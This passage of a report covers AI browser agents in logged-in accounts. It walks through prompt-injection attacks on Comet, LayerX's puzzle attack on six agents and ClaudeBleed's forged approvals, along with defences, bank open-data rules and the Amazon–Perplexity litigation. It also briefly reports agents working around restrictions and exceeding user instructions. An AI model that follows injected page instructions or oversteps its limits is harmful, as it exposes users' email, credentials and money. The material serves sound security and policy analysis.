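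Willison did see promise in a research design called CaMeL, in which a model plans the steps from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence the plan. This design is hard to apply to a browser, where the next click often depends on what the last page showed.

Perplexity knew about the danger before Brave's report. It hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet before its release, and in April 2025 the testers built five web pages that each got the assistant to send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. In Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026), Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity may have blocked those five pages, but Brave got into the user's Gmail by another route three months after the tests.

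### Fake checks, a game and forged approvals

All five of the Trail of Bits pages relied on the user asking for a summary. One presented a fake anti-abuse check that required the agent to copy the text of a second page and submit it. Another was supposedly split into three fragments that the agent had to collect and join. In both cases, an address on the attacker's site redirected the browser to Gmail, so the agent copied the user's email as if it were part of the page or the check. In the fragments attack, the agent then put the text into a web address on the attacker's site, and opening that address sent the text to the attacker.

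A variant added a fake system warning that the agent would be shut down if it failed. The attack worked only when the warning contained several spelling mistakes the testers had made. When they corrected the mistakes, the agent recognised the warning as a fraud and ignored it. This suggests that a defence tested on one version of an attack may fail on another that a person would find almost identical.

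In July 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a test of Anthropic's Chrome extension and five AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. The researchers asked each agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that accepted only wrong answers, such as five for two plus two. Once the agent had accepted these rules, the next step was to copy text from another page, which redirected to a private repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in. All six agents copied a server's login credentials from the repository and gave them to the puzzle page.

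LayerX had reported the problem to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. It lists OpenAI's product as fixed and Anthropic's patch as failed. LayerX says Perplexity closed the report without acting and the other three companies didn't reply. LayerX planted the credentials in a plain text file for the test and gives no success rates, so the result shows that the trick could work on all six products but not how often. The reports were six to nine months old when LayerX published.

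LayerX's other finding, ClaudeBleed, from May 2026, involved a browser extension rather than a misleading web page. Anthropic's Claude extension accepts messages from pages on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site. Other extensions can run scripts inside those pages, and the Claude extension checked only which site a message came from, not who had written the script that sent it. According to LayerX, an extension with no special permissions could therefore give Claude instructions as if it were the user. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) compares this to a fake remote control.

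The researchers used it to share a private file from Google Drive, take source code from GitHub and send email in the user's name. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but their extension could answer for the user by sending approval repeatedly until Claude went ahead. Claude still refused some actions, so they renamed the "Share" button on a page to "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it.

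LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about it and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that accepted the messages. The May 6 update instead kept that part and added approval prompts in Claude's side panel, where other extensions can't click. The prompts don't appear in the mode that lets Claude act without asking, and LayerX found a way to open a session that behaved like that mode even when the user hadn't chosen it.

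To use ClaudeBleed, an attacker has to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than posting a comment. But training a model to distrust web pages doesn't protect against it, because the malicious instructions arrive through the channel the model is supposed to trust.

### The same attack in a cloud browser

Suppose the utility emails its six-digit code, and the utility account is the only one the user has signed in to in a cloud browser. Later, the agent uses that browser to compare hotels and reads a page with instructions like those in the Comet attack. The agent can open the utility account, find the user's email address, and reach the login page by logging out or adding a full stop to the host name. But the attacker doesn't get a login, because the agent needs a password that the model has never received, and the code goes to an inbox that the cloud browser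 can't open.

The agent could still leak the home address and payment history from the open session. It might also change the account's email address to the attacker's, so that later codes and password resets went there. The utility might prevent this by requiring step-up authentication or confirmation from the old address.

If the user has signed in to their email in the cloud browser, perhaps so that the agent could find a hotel booking, the attack works again. The agent can reset the utility password, read the code and pass both on. It can repeat this at any site that uses the same inbox for password resets, including sites the user has never mentioned to it. The attack could also start with an email instead of a web page. A cloud agent may do all this overnight, without the user sitting in front of the browser as they were when Comet opened Gmail.

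Keeping email out of the cloud browser achieves little if the assistant can read it another way. If Gmail is connected as an app, the model can get the code there and type it into the browser. A separate mailbox for the agent's codes has the same weakness if the model can read the messages.

### How often attacks succeed now

Most of these demonstrations used products from 2025, and newer models are much harder to mislead. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. In late 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder reports that in 2026, no attacks succeeded against browser agents using Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety was in resisting prompt injection.

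Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate may not be zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for methods the tests left out.

Attacks still sometimes succeed in broader tests. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark based on attacks from public competitions, where attackers try to cause serious harm such as data theft or an unwanted payment. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model matched or improved on its predecessor, Fable 5, in every type of environment tested, including browsers.

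OpenAI's results are in a similar range. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other material succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. TechRepublic notes that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the probability of a real break-in. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust.

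Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Some test scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and repeated attempts helped mainly with the easier ones.

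An attacker on the web can also try many victims at once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which reaches every agent that summarises them. If a hidden comment worked on only 0.5% of the agents that read it, the attacker would still get 50 accounts from 10,000 agents.

These rates cover instructions hidden in material the agent reads, so they don't apply to a flaw like ClaudeBleed. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept authorisation claims it can't verify.

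### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that agents had also worked around restrictions when no attacker was involved. The most dependable limits are therefore those that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output.

The Comet attack would have failed at the start if the agent had lacked the user's sessions. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion, and it doesn't. An attacker could have stolen nothing through a summary tool that had no cookies and couldn't navigate, even if the comment completely fooled the model. For the invoice, the equivalent is a browser profile that contains only the utility login.

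Using separate sessions is less convenient. Each profile needs its own login, usually with another code, and some errands involve two accounts, such as finding a booking number in an email and entering it on an airline's website. If the same model reads the email in one profile and carries text to the airline's site in another, an instruction in an email can still affect what it does on that site. It would be safer for the user to copy the booking number into the request, so that the agent doesn't need to open the inbox.

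Limiting which sites a task may reach helps when the agent has to work in a browser with many open sessions. If Comet had confined the summary to Reddit, the agent couldn't have opened the Perplexity account or Gmail. The software has to check both the address the agent requests and the page where the browser ends up, because Trail of Bits and LayerX both used harmless-looking addresses that redirected to private accounts. It should also reject variations of a site's name, such as the one with the extra full stop, unless someone has approved them.

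Confining an agent to one site works less well where strangers can post. An agent confined to GitHub could read hidden instructions in a public repository and then open a private one. The limit suits the invoice errand well because outsiders can write little on a utility's billing pages, but it has to allow any other company's site that the utility uses for billing.

Checks on actions can catch some of what remains. Chaikin and Sahib recommend comparing each proposed action with what the user asked for, independently of the model that proposed it. In some of its products, Anthropic uses one check to look for injected instructions in material before the model acts on it, and another to block potentially dangerous actions before they happen. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently, but a single well-disguised attack might still do so.

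How well such a check works depends on the request. Opening Gmail has nothing to do with summarising a Reddit thread, so even a simple check should stop it. But if the user asks an agent to sort out their bills, opening Gmail is a reasonable step, so it is much harder to tell when the agent shouldn't be doing it. The check also needs to examine what a click will do, because a check based only on the button's label will allow a click on "Request feedback", the renamed button in the ClaudeBleed tests.

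Agents often need the user's confirmation only for actions with consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment. In the Comet attack, the damaging step was reading an email, which changes nothing and may not seem to need approval. LayerX recommends asking the user before an agent reads anything in a logged-in account. A user who wanted a summary of a Reddit page could easily have refused a request to open Gmail.

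The approval also has to come from the user. ClaudeBleed worked partly because Claude accepted a general "yes" through a channel that another extension could use. LayerX recommends that each approval cover one specific action and work only once, much as banks can tie an approval to a single payment. But frequent prompts again lead people to approve without reading, and Anthropic offers the mode that acts without asking because repeated confirmations are a nuisance. Limiting the agent to certain sites can reduce the number of prompts. If the software lets the agent move freely within the utility's billing pages and asks only when the agent tries to leave them, the user will seldom see a prompt while it fetches an invoice and will have good reason to suspect one that mentions Gmail.

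## How bank data services moved away from shared passwords

Software logged in as its user long before browser agents existed. From the late 1990s, budgeting services asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in to each bank's website and copied the balances and transactions from its pages. Banks, regulators and the services themselves took about twenty years to replace most of this with access under the service's own identity. European law went furthest. It also ties a customer's approval of an online payment to one amount and one payee.

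### Handing over the bank password

The practice is usually called screen scraping. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) defines it as a consumer giving a third party their login details and permission to "scrape" information from the bank's user interface. The service stored the password and logged in again whenever it needed new data, often at night. If the bank asked for a one-time code, the service had to get it from the customer.

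Some payment services worked the same way. At a German online shop, a customer could choose Sofort and type their bank login into Sofort's page, followed by the one-time code that authorised the transfer. Sofort entered both at the bank, made the transfer and told the shop that the money was on its way.

A budgeting service needed only to read balances, but it held a password that might also let it move money. To cut off one service, the customer had to change the password, which cut off every other service that used it. The bank saw logins from a data centre and couldn't easily distinguish a budgeting service from a thief. Customers also got used to typing bank passwords into other companies' pages. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, agreed in 2021 to pay $58 million to settle claims that it had collected more data than the apps needed and made its login screens look like the banks'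 own. It denied wrongdoing.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, complained in his 2016 letter to shareholders that these services took more data than they needed and kept taking it for years after customers stopped using them. He warned that if a rogue employee of such a service used a customer's password to steal money, the customer, not the bank, would bear the loss.

Banks also had commercial reasons to object. German banks' terms barred customers from entering their login details and codes on sites like Sofort's, which competed with the banks' own payment service. In 2016 the German competition authority ruled that these terms were illegal and did not accept that security required them.

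### Licensed services and separate interfaces

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, required banks to give outside services access to customer accounts, but only if a regulator had approved those services. The directive covers account information services, which read accounts, and payment initiation services, which start payments. The technical rules are in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, most of which took effect in September 2019.

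Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to read their bank account. The company behind the app first registers with a national regulator and obtains a digital certificate that states its name, registration number and what it may do. It presents this certificate whenever it connects to the bank. In the most common arrangement, the app sends the customer to the bank's own website or app to log in, so the company never handles the password. The bank then gives the company access to the accounts the customer chose.

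By law, an account information service may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. It may fetch the data no more than four times a day when the customer isn't actively requesting it, unless the bank agrees to more. The law also bars a payment initiation service from changing the amount or the payee.

Most banks provide a dedicated interface for software, so services don't have to read web pages. The regulation still allows a service to scrape through the customer's login page when that interface fails, for example when five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds. This does not apply if a regulator has exempted the bank. Unlike the old scrapers, the service must identify itself to the bank.

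Customers have to pass strong customer authentication, the EU's version of MFA, when they open their account online, make an electronic payment or take any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The factors must be independent, so that breaking one doesn't compromise the other. A cloud service that stores a password and a TOTP seed in one record would have trouble meeting that condition. Under the regulation, online banking sessions also end after five minutes without activity, so an agent can't log in to a European bank once and use the same session to download next month's statement.

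An account information service can keep its access for longer, but the customer has to authenticate again periodically. The interval was originally at most 90 days, and some banks demanded a new login every time. After budgeting companies complained that this drove customers away, the EU extended the interval to 180 days from July 2023 and required banks to allow it. The customer renews the authentication, not the consent, which has no fixed expiry date. If a customer forgets about an app and ignores the renewal request, the app stops receiving new data within about six months.

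### An approval that fits only one payment

For online payments, the EU requires dynamic linking. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

Suppose the utility's invoice is for €84, and the user asks the agent to pay it through the bank's website. The agent fills in the payment form. The bank sends the details to its app on the user's phone, which displays "€84.00 to" and the utility's name and account number. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the app calculates a code. The regulation prescribes no formula, but this one would do:

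code = Truncate(HMAC(K, amount ‖ payee's account ‖ challenge))

K is a secret key that the phone shares with the bank, and the challenge is a number the bank generated for this payment. ‖ means that the app joins the values. Time-based codes are computed in a similar way, but without the payment details.

Suppose the agent, before it submits the payment, reads a hidden instruction saying that the utility has moved to a new bank. It replaces the utility's account number with the attacker's and submits the payment with the user's code. When the bank runs the formula on these details, the result doesn't match the code because the account number is different, so the bank rejects the payment. The same would happen if the agent changed €84 to €840. An ordinary code from an authenticator app would not have stopped this, because it is valid for any payment made in that half-minute.

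The result depends on when the agent is misled. If the hidden instruction is in the invoice, the agent may enter the attacker's account number from the start. The bank then asks the user to approve €84 to that account, and if the user does, the code matches and the payment goes through. The only protection left is the payment details shown on the user's phone. These are better evidence than the reason an agent gives in a 1Password request, because the bank generates them from the payment it is about to make and the agent doesn't control the phone. But few people know their utility's account number, and the agent could have entered the utility's name next to the attacker's number.

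Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a customer approves a transfer, and warn the customer if it doesn't. This removes much of the risk that a person making the payment will send money to the wrong account. But if the warning appears only in the agent's browser, the user won't see it and the agent might click past it.

Banks may also skip strong authentication for some payments, including remote payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total, and payments to recipients on the customer's trusted list. Adding someone to that list requires authentication. A misled agent could therefore make a small payment without the user's approval at a bank that uses the small-payment exemption.

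Dynamic linking is a strict form of step-up authentication. A utility could use the same idea when someone changes the bank details on an account, by asking the customer to approve the specific new account number on their phone. An agent could not use that approval to enter a different number.

### Agreements first in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act has given US consumers a right to their financial data since 2010, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not finish the detailed rules it required until October 2024. In the meantime, banks and data companies negotiated their own terms. In 2017, for example, JPMorgan and Intuit, the owner of the budgeting app Mint, agreed that customers could share data without giving Intuit their passwords. The customer logs in at the bank, which issues the service a token, usually through OAuth. An industry group, the Financial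 Data Exchange, developed a common interface, and a vendor's *Section 1033 Status Tracker* reports that the market is converging on it.

At least 100 million US consumers had authorised a third party to access their financial data by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, though that figure includes people who shared their passwords. Interfaces are most common at larger banks, because building and maintaining them costs small banks relatively more.

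Private agreements also let the banks set the price. JPMorgan told data companies that it would charge for access, partly because many requests relied on permission the customer had given once, when opening an account with an app, rather than on anything the customer was doing at the time. In September 2025 it announced an agreement with Plaid that included fees. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have prohibited such fees and limited data collection to one year per authorisation and to what was "reasonably necessary" for the service the customer had requested.

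That rule is not in force. Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised it, and a court suspended its compliance dates on October 29, 2025 (CFPB, *Personal financial data rights*). The first deadline passed in April 2026, and the law firm Cozen O'Connor describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice" (*Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026).

The CFPB, under new leadership, is rewriting its Section 1033 open banking rule. The bureau sent a new proposal for White House review in August 2026 without making the text public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The review was still under way in October, when the data company Bloom Credit updated *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that one option is to let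 banks charge after a set number of free requests. An assistant that checks an account every hour would soon use up the free requests.

In its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB also asked who can serve as a consumer's "representative" when requesting data, a question that could matter more for agents. A narrow definition, such as one covering only guardians and trustees, might leave AI agents and budgeting apps with no legal right to the data and dependent on whatever access banks agreed to. Two bills in the New York legislature, both still in committee in October, would require banks to provide an interface for data requests and would ban fees, whatever the CFPB decides.

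The EU is also replacing its rules. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation and a third payment services directive, PSD3. The Commission's original proposal included a dashboard at each bank where customers could see which services had access to their data and withdraw that access. The new rules allow a transition period of more than a year after adoption, so PSD2 and the 2018 regulation still apply.

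### Banks and AI agents in 2026

Bank customers are sharing their passwords again, now with AI agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in October that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent their login, which breaks most banks' rules even if the customer agreed to everything the agent did. Mills's unnamed sources said some agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions.

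The evidence for that last claim is thin. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The banks may be unable to settle the matter themselves. Impersonation usually makes agents hard to tell apart, and one executive said that the bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or an agent the customer had authorised from an unauthorised one.

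Several banks have responded by blocking or limiting agents. Morgan Stanley has begun to block them. Dimon said on October 13 that JPMorgan would not admit just any outside agent (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Citi does not let agents log in or make transactions, but its customers can give some data services read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. Mills reports that most banks allow read-only access or are moving toward it.

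As in the dispute over Sofort, the banks' security concerns coincide with their commercial interests. Albu notes that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would benefit many customers but cost the banks money. The security argument is still sound, because an agent with a full login can empty an account. Read-only access prevents that and still lets the agent find a better savings rate.

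Liability for transfers made by AI agents is unsettled. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to whoever made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear how this applies when a stranger's web page has misled an AI model. Lawyers expect such cases to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

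### Banks and other websites

Read-only access is the most useful part of the banking precedent for the invoice errand. If the utility gave an agent the kind of access that a European bank gives a budgeting app, the agent could fetch invoices for months without the password. It could not change the tariff, even if it tried to follow a hidden instruction to do so. Some North American utilities already offer something close to this through a standard called Green Button, which lets customers authorise another company to collect their energy-use data directly from the utility.

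A licence would provide less reassurance about an agent than about a budgeting service. The old scrapers ran much the same steps every night, so a regulator that had examined the company could roughly predict what its software would do. A browser agent chooses its steps as it goes, and text written by strangers can influence those choices. Bank data can contain such text, because people who send money can often add a message that appears in the recipient's transaction list. An agent with read-only access to the account couldn't make a payment in response, but it could leak what it had read if it also had access to the web.

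The larger difference is that European regulators could order all banks to provide access, while no single regulator supervises all websites. Even with that power, and with only several thousand banks holding similar kinds of data, nearly four years passed between the adoption of PSD2 and the date its technical rules took effect. There are many millions of websites, with everything from invoices to dental appointments behind their login pages. If small banks find an interface expensive, a town's water company is unlikely to build one for the few customers who use agents. Browser agents are attractive partly because they can use such sites as they are.

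A cheaper arrangement, based on the European fallback rule, could let software use the ordinary web pages but require it to identify itself. OpenAI's cloud browser already signs its requests, so a utility can recognise it without building anything new for software. However, a European bank has to admit a licensed service that identifies itself, and most websites have no such duty. Whether they may turn away an agent sent by a customer is at issue in Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta.

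## Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta over agents in customer accounts

Amazon does not want other companies' AI agents in its customers' accounts. Its terms of service require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser was shopping in customers' accounts anyway, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. The Perplexity case produced the first US federal appeals court ruling on how the law against hacking applies to such agents.

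### From a letter to a lawsuit

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent to Perplexity on October 31, 2025, gives Amazon's version of the dispute. According to the letter, the dispute began a year earlier with "Buy with Pro", a Perplexity feature that ordered goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts managed by Perplexity. This made it hard for customers to return their purchases. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

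Comet's agent, by contrast, uses the customer's own Amazon account, in a browser on the customer's computer. According to Kaba, Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025, although Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the agent. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "bullying", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported. Amazon then sued, alleging that the agent posed as a human customer. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes hacking a crime and also lets victims sue. On its main claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused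 at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

### Whose permission counts?

The customers had given Comet permission to use their accounts. Amazon argued that their permission wasn't enough, citing *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social networks. With its users' permission, it accessed their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The court held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given permission. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then takes a shotgun into the bank. The bank can eject and ban that person despite the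 friend's permission.

The Comet case is closely similar, since Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a block. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco called the question close but sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", Search Engine Journal reported. Her preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

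One objection to Judge Chesney's order was that it treated a breach of contract as a computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Comet's failure to identify itself was at most a breach of Amazon's terms, which is not hacking under *Van Buren*. It adds that the terms on agents bind Amazon's customers, not Perplexity.

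### Who is accessing Amazon's computers?

The Ninth Circuit instead first asked whether Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers at all, before asking whether it had permission. The answer depends on whether the customer or the company that makes the agent is accessing the site when a customer's agent logs in.

According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that one could picture the user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity going in, and that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer broke, so the user couldn't be the only one shopping.

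On August 4, 2026, the three judges ruled for Perplexity and threw out the injunction. They began with how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the steps. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant, Comet's agent, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as what to click. The browser then sends the next request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

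The court rejected the remaining possibility, that Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool. The court concluded that the customer was the person using that tool, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

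The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

*Power Ventures* is still good law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the judges in the new case said that the earlier court had focused on authorisation and assumed that Power was accessing Facebook's computers. They also considered a case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. They acknowledged that Comet's agent does more than that passive extension, but in both cases the company's own servers were not communicating with the site.

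Even if the agent is a tool and can't itself break the law, the court still had to decide who was using it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, shows why the path of the traffic is a poor guide to that question. Perplexity could put a smaller model inside the browser, and the agent could then keep shopping with no connection to Perplexity, but Amazon would probably still object. A company could also send its own requests through a customer's browser to disguise where they came from. Most engineers would say that the company was accessing the site, even though all the traffic came from the customer's computer.

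It seems more useful to ask whose wishes the agent was carrying out. If a customer asks for last month's utility invoice and the agent opens the billing page, the customer is accessing the utility's website in the ordinary sense. If the agent also looks through old bills to collect prices for its maker, the customer has no part in that access. An agent that follows an injected instruction is harder to classify, because neither the customer nor the maker meant it to open the account. The attacker did, and may be the only one with the intent that the CFAA requires.

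### What the ruling leaves undecided

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, and said it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It ruled only on the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continues. Amazon could still try other claims, such as interference with its property or its contracts.

Perplexity's customers may face more risk than Perplexity does. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. If the customer, rather than Perplexity, is accessing the site, then the customer is also breaking those terms. Amazon is unlikely to sue customers for letting software shop for them, but it could suspend their accounts.

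Companies can also lose under contract law after winning under the CFAA. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping.

The ruling offers less protection to cloud browsers. When an agent runs on its provider's server, that server sends the password and requests the pages, which the court said Perplexity's servers did not do. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use, and Ropes & Gray warns that a different design could lead to a different result.

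A provider could reply that the customer is still in charge and has only rented the computer. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, mentions a copyright case about Cablevision, which ran video recorders for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a person who tells a cloud browser to fetch an invoice is the one accessing the utility's website. No appeals court has yet applied this reasoning to an agent.

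If judges do treat the two designs differently, providers worried about lawsuits would run the agent on the customer's laptop, even though an attacker could steal more there because a misled agent can reach every open account. A provider more worried about prompt injection might well choose the server.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then returned to the lower court and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The ruling depends heavily on the finding that Perplexity's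 servers don't contact Amazon's. If Amazon could disprove that, the case would look much more like *Power Ventures*.

### Amazon blocks Muse

The Perplexity ruling doesn't clearly cover agents like Meta's Muse. Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so when it shops on Amazon, Meta's computers contact Amazon's. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon blocked the agent on September 20, 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Customers who try to use Muse on Amazon get an automatic message about unauthorised access. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

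Part of the security concern is that even when 1Password fills in the password for Muse, the logged-in session stays on Meta's virtual machine, which Amazon can't inspect.

Privacy is also a reasonable concern, because an agent in an Amazon account can see years of purchases, and Meta earns its money from advertising. But Amazon sells advertising too, and it has its own shopping assistants, Alexa and Rufus. A customer who shops through Muse may never see Amazon's sponsored products.

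Amazon can block agents without a court's help. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity probably wasn't hacking, but it didn't decide that Amazon has to serve Perplexity's agent. Cloud agents are comparatively easy to block because their requests come from the provider's data centres, so Amazon's block may push some customers toward agents on their own laptops, which are harder to detect.

### The case for the customer's choice

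A web browser has always acted on behalf of its user. It can block advertisements, translate a page or read it aloud to someone who can't see it, all without the website's permission. Educated Guesswork argues that a browser agent is one more feature of this kind. An agent could give many other people the kind of help with paperwork that executives get from their assistants.

On this view, Amazon is wrong to complain that Comet degrades the shopping experience. Kaba's letter says that the agent may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add a purchase to a delivery that is already on its way. These may be real faults, but a customer who minds them can stop using the agent. Amazon also ranks products higher in its results when sellers pay for it, and an agent can ignore those placements. The Ninth Circuit also found the complaint weak, saying that customers would blame the agent for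 a bad experience because they had chosen to use it.

The argument also applies beyond shopping. If a site can decide in its terms which software its visitors may use, and can sue the maker of any other software, it could also sue the makers of ad blockers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supported Perplexity in court (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) also has several other signatories). So did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute. Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight Institute, said after the ruling that computer crime laws shouldn't penalise "tools that automate a user's access to their own information". He was thinking partly of journalists and researchers, who use such tools to study how large platforms behave (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth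 Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

### The case for the site's control

A misled agent in a logged-in account can harm people other than its user, unlike a bad ad blocker, which mostly harms the person who picked it. The agent can order goods for a thief or post fake reviews. The site then has to investigate, refund the customer and perhaps absorb the loss, though it had no say in which agent the customer used. Kaba points out in the letter that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

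Undisclosed agents also make it harder to catch criminals, because an agent working for an honest customer can set off the same alarms as a thief. The site must then either ignore those alarms and miss more thieves, or act on them and lock out honest customers.

The appeals court found that Amazon had weak evidence of harm from Comet and limited evidence of cyber-risk. Educated Guesswork says that shops don't sue the makers of ordinary browsers over security flaws, even though some of those flaws could do as much damage. Amazon has also warned customers that Honey, a browser extension that finds coupons, was a security risk, so its warnings about other companies' shopping tools deserve some scepticism.

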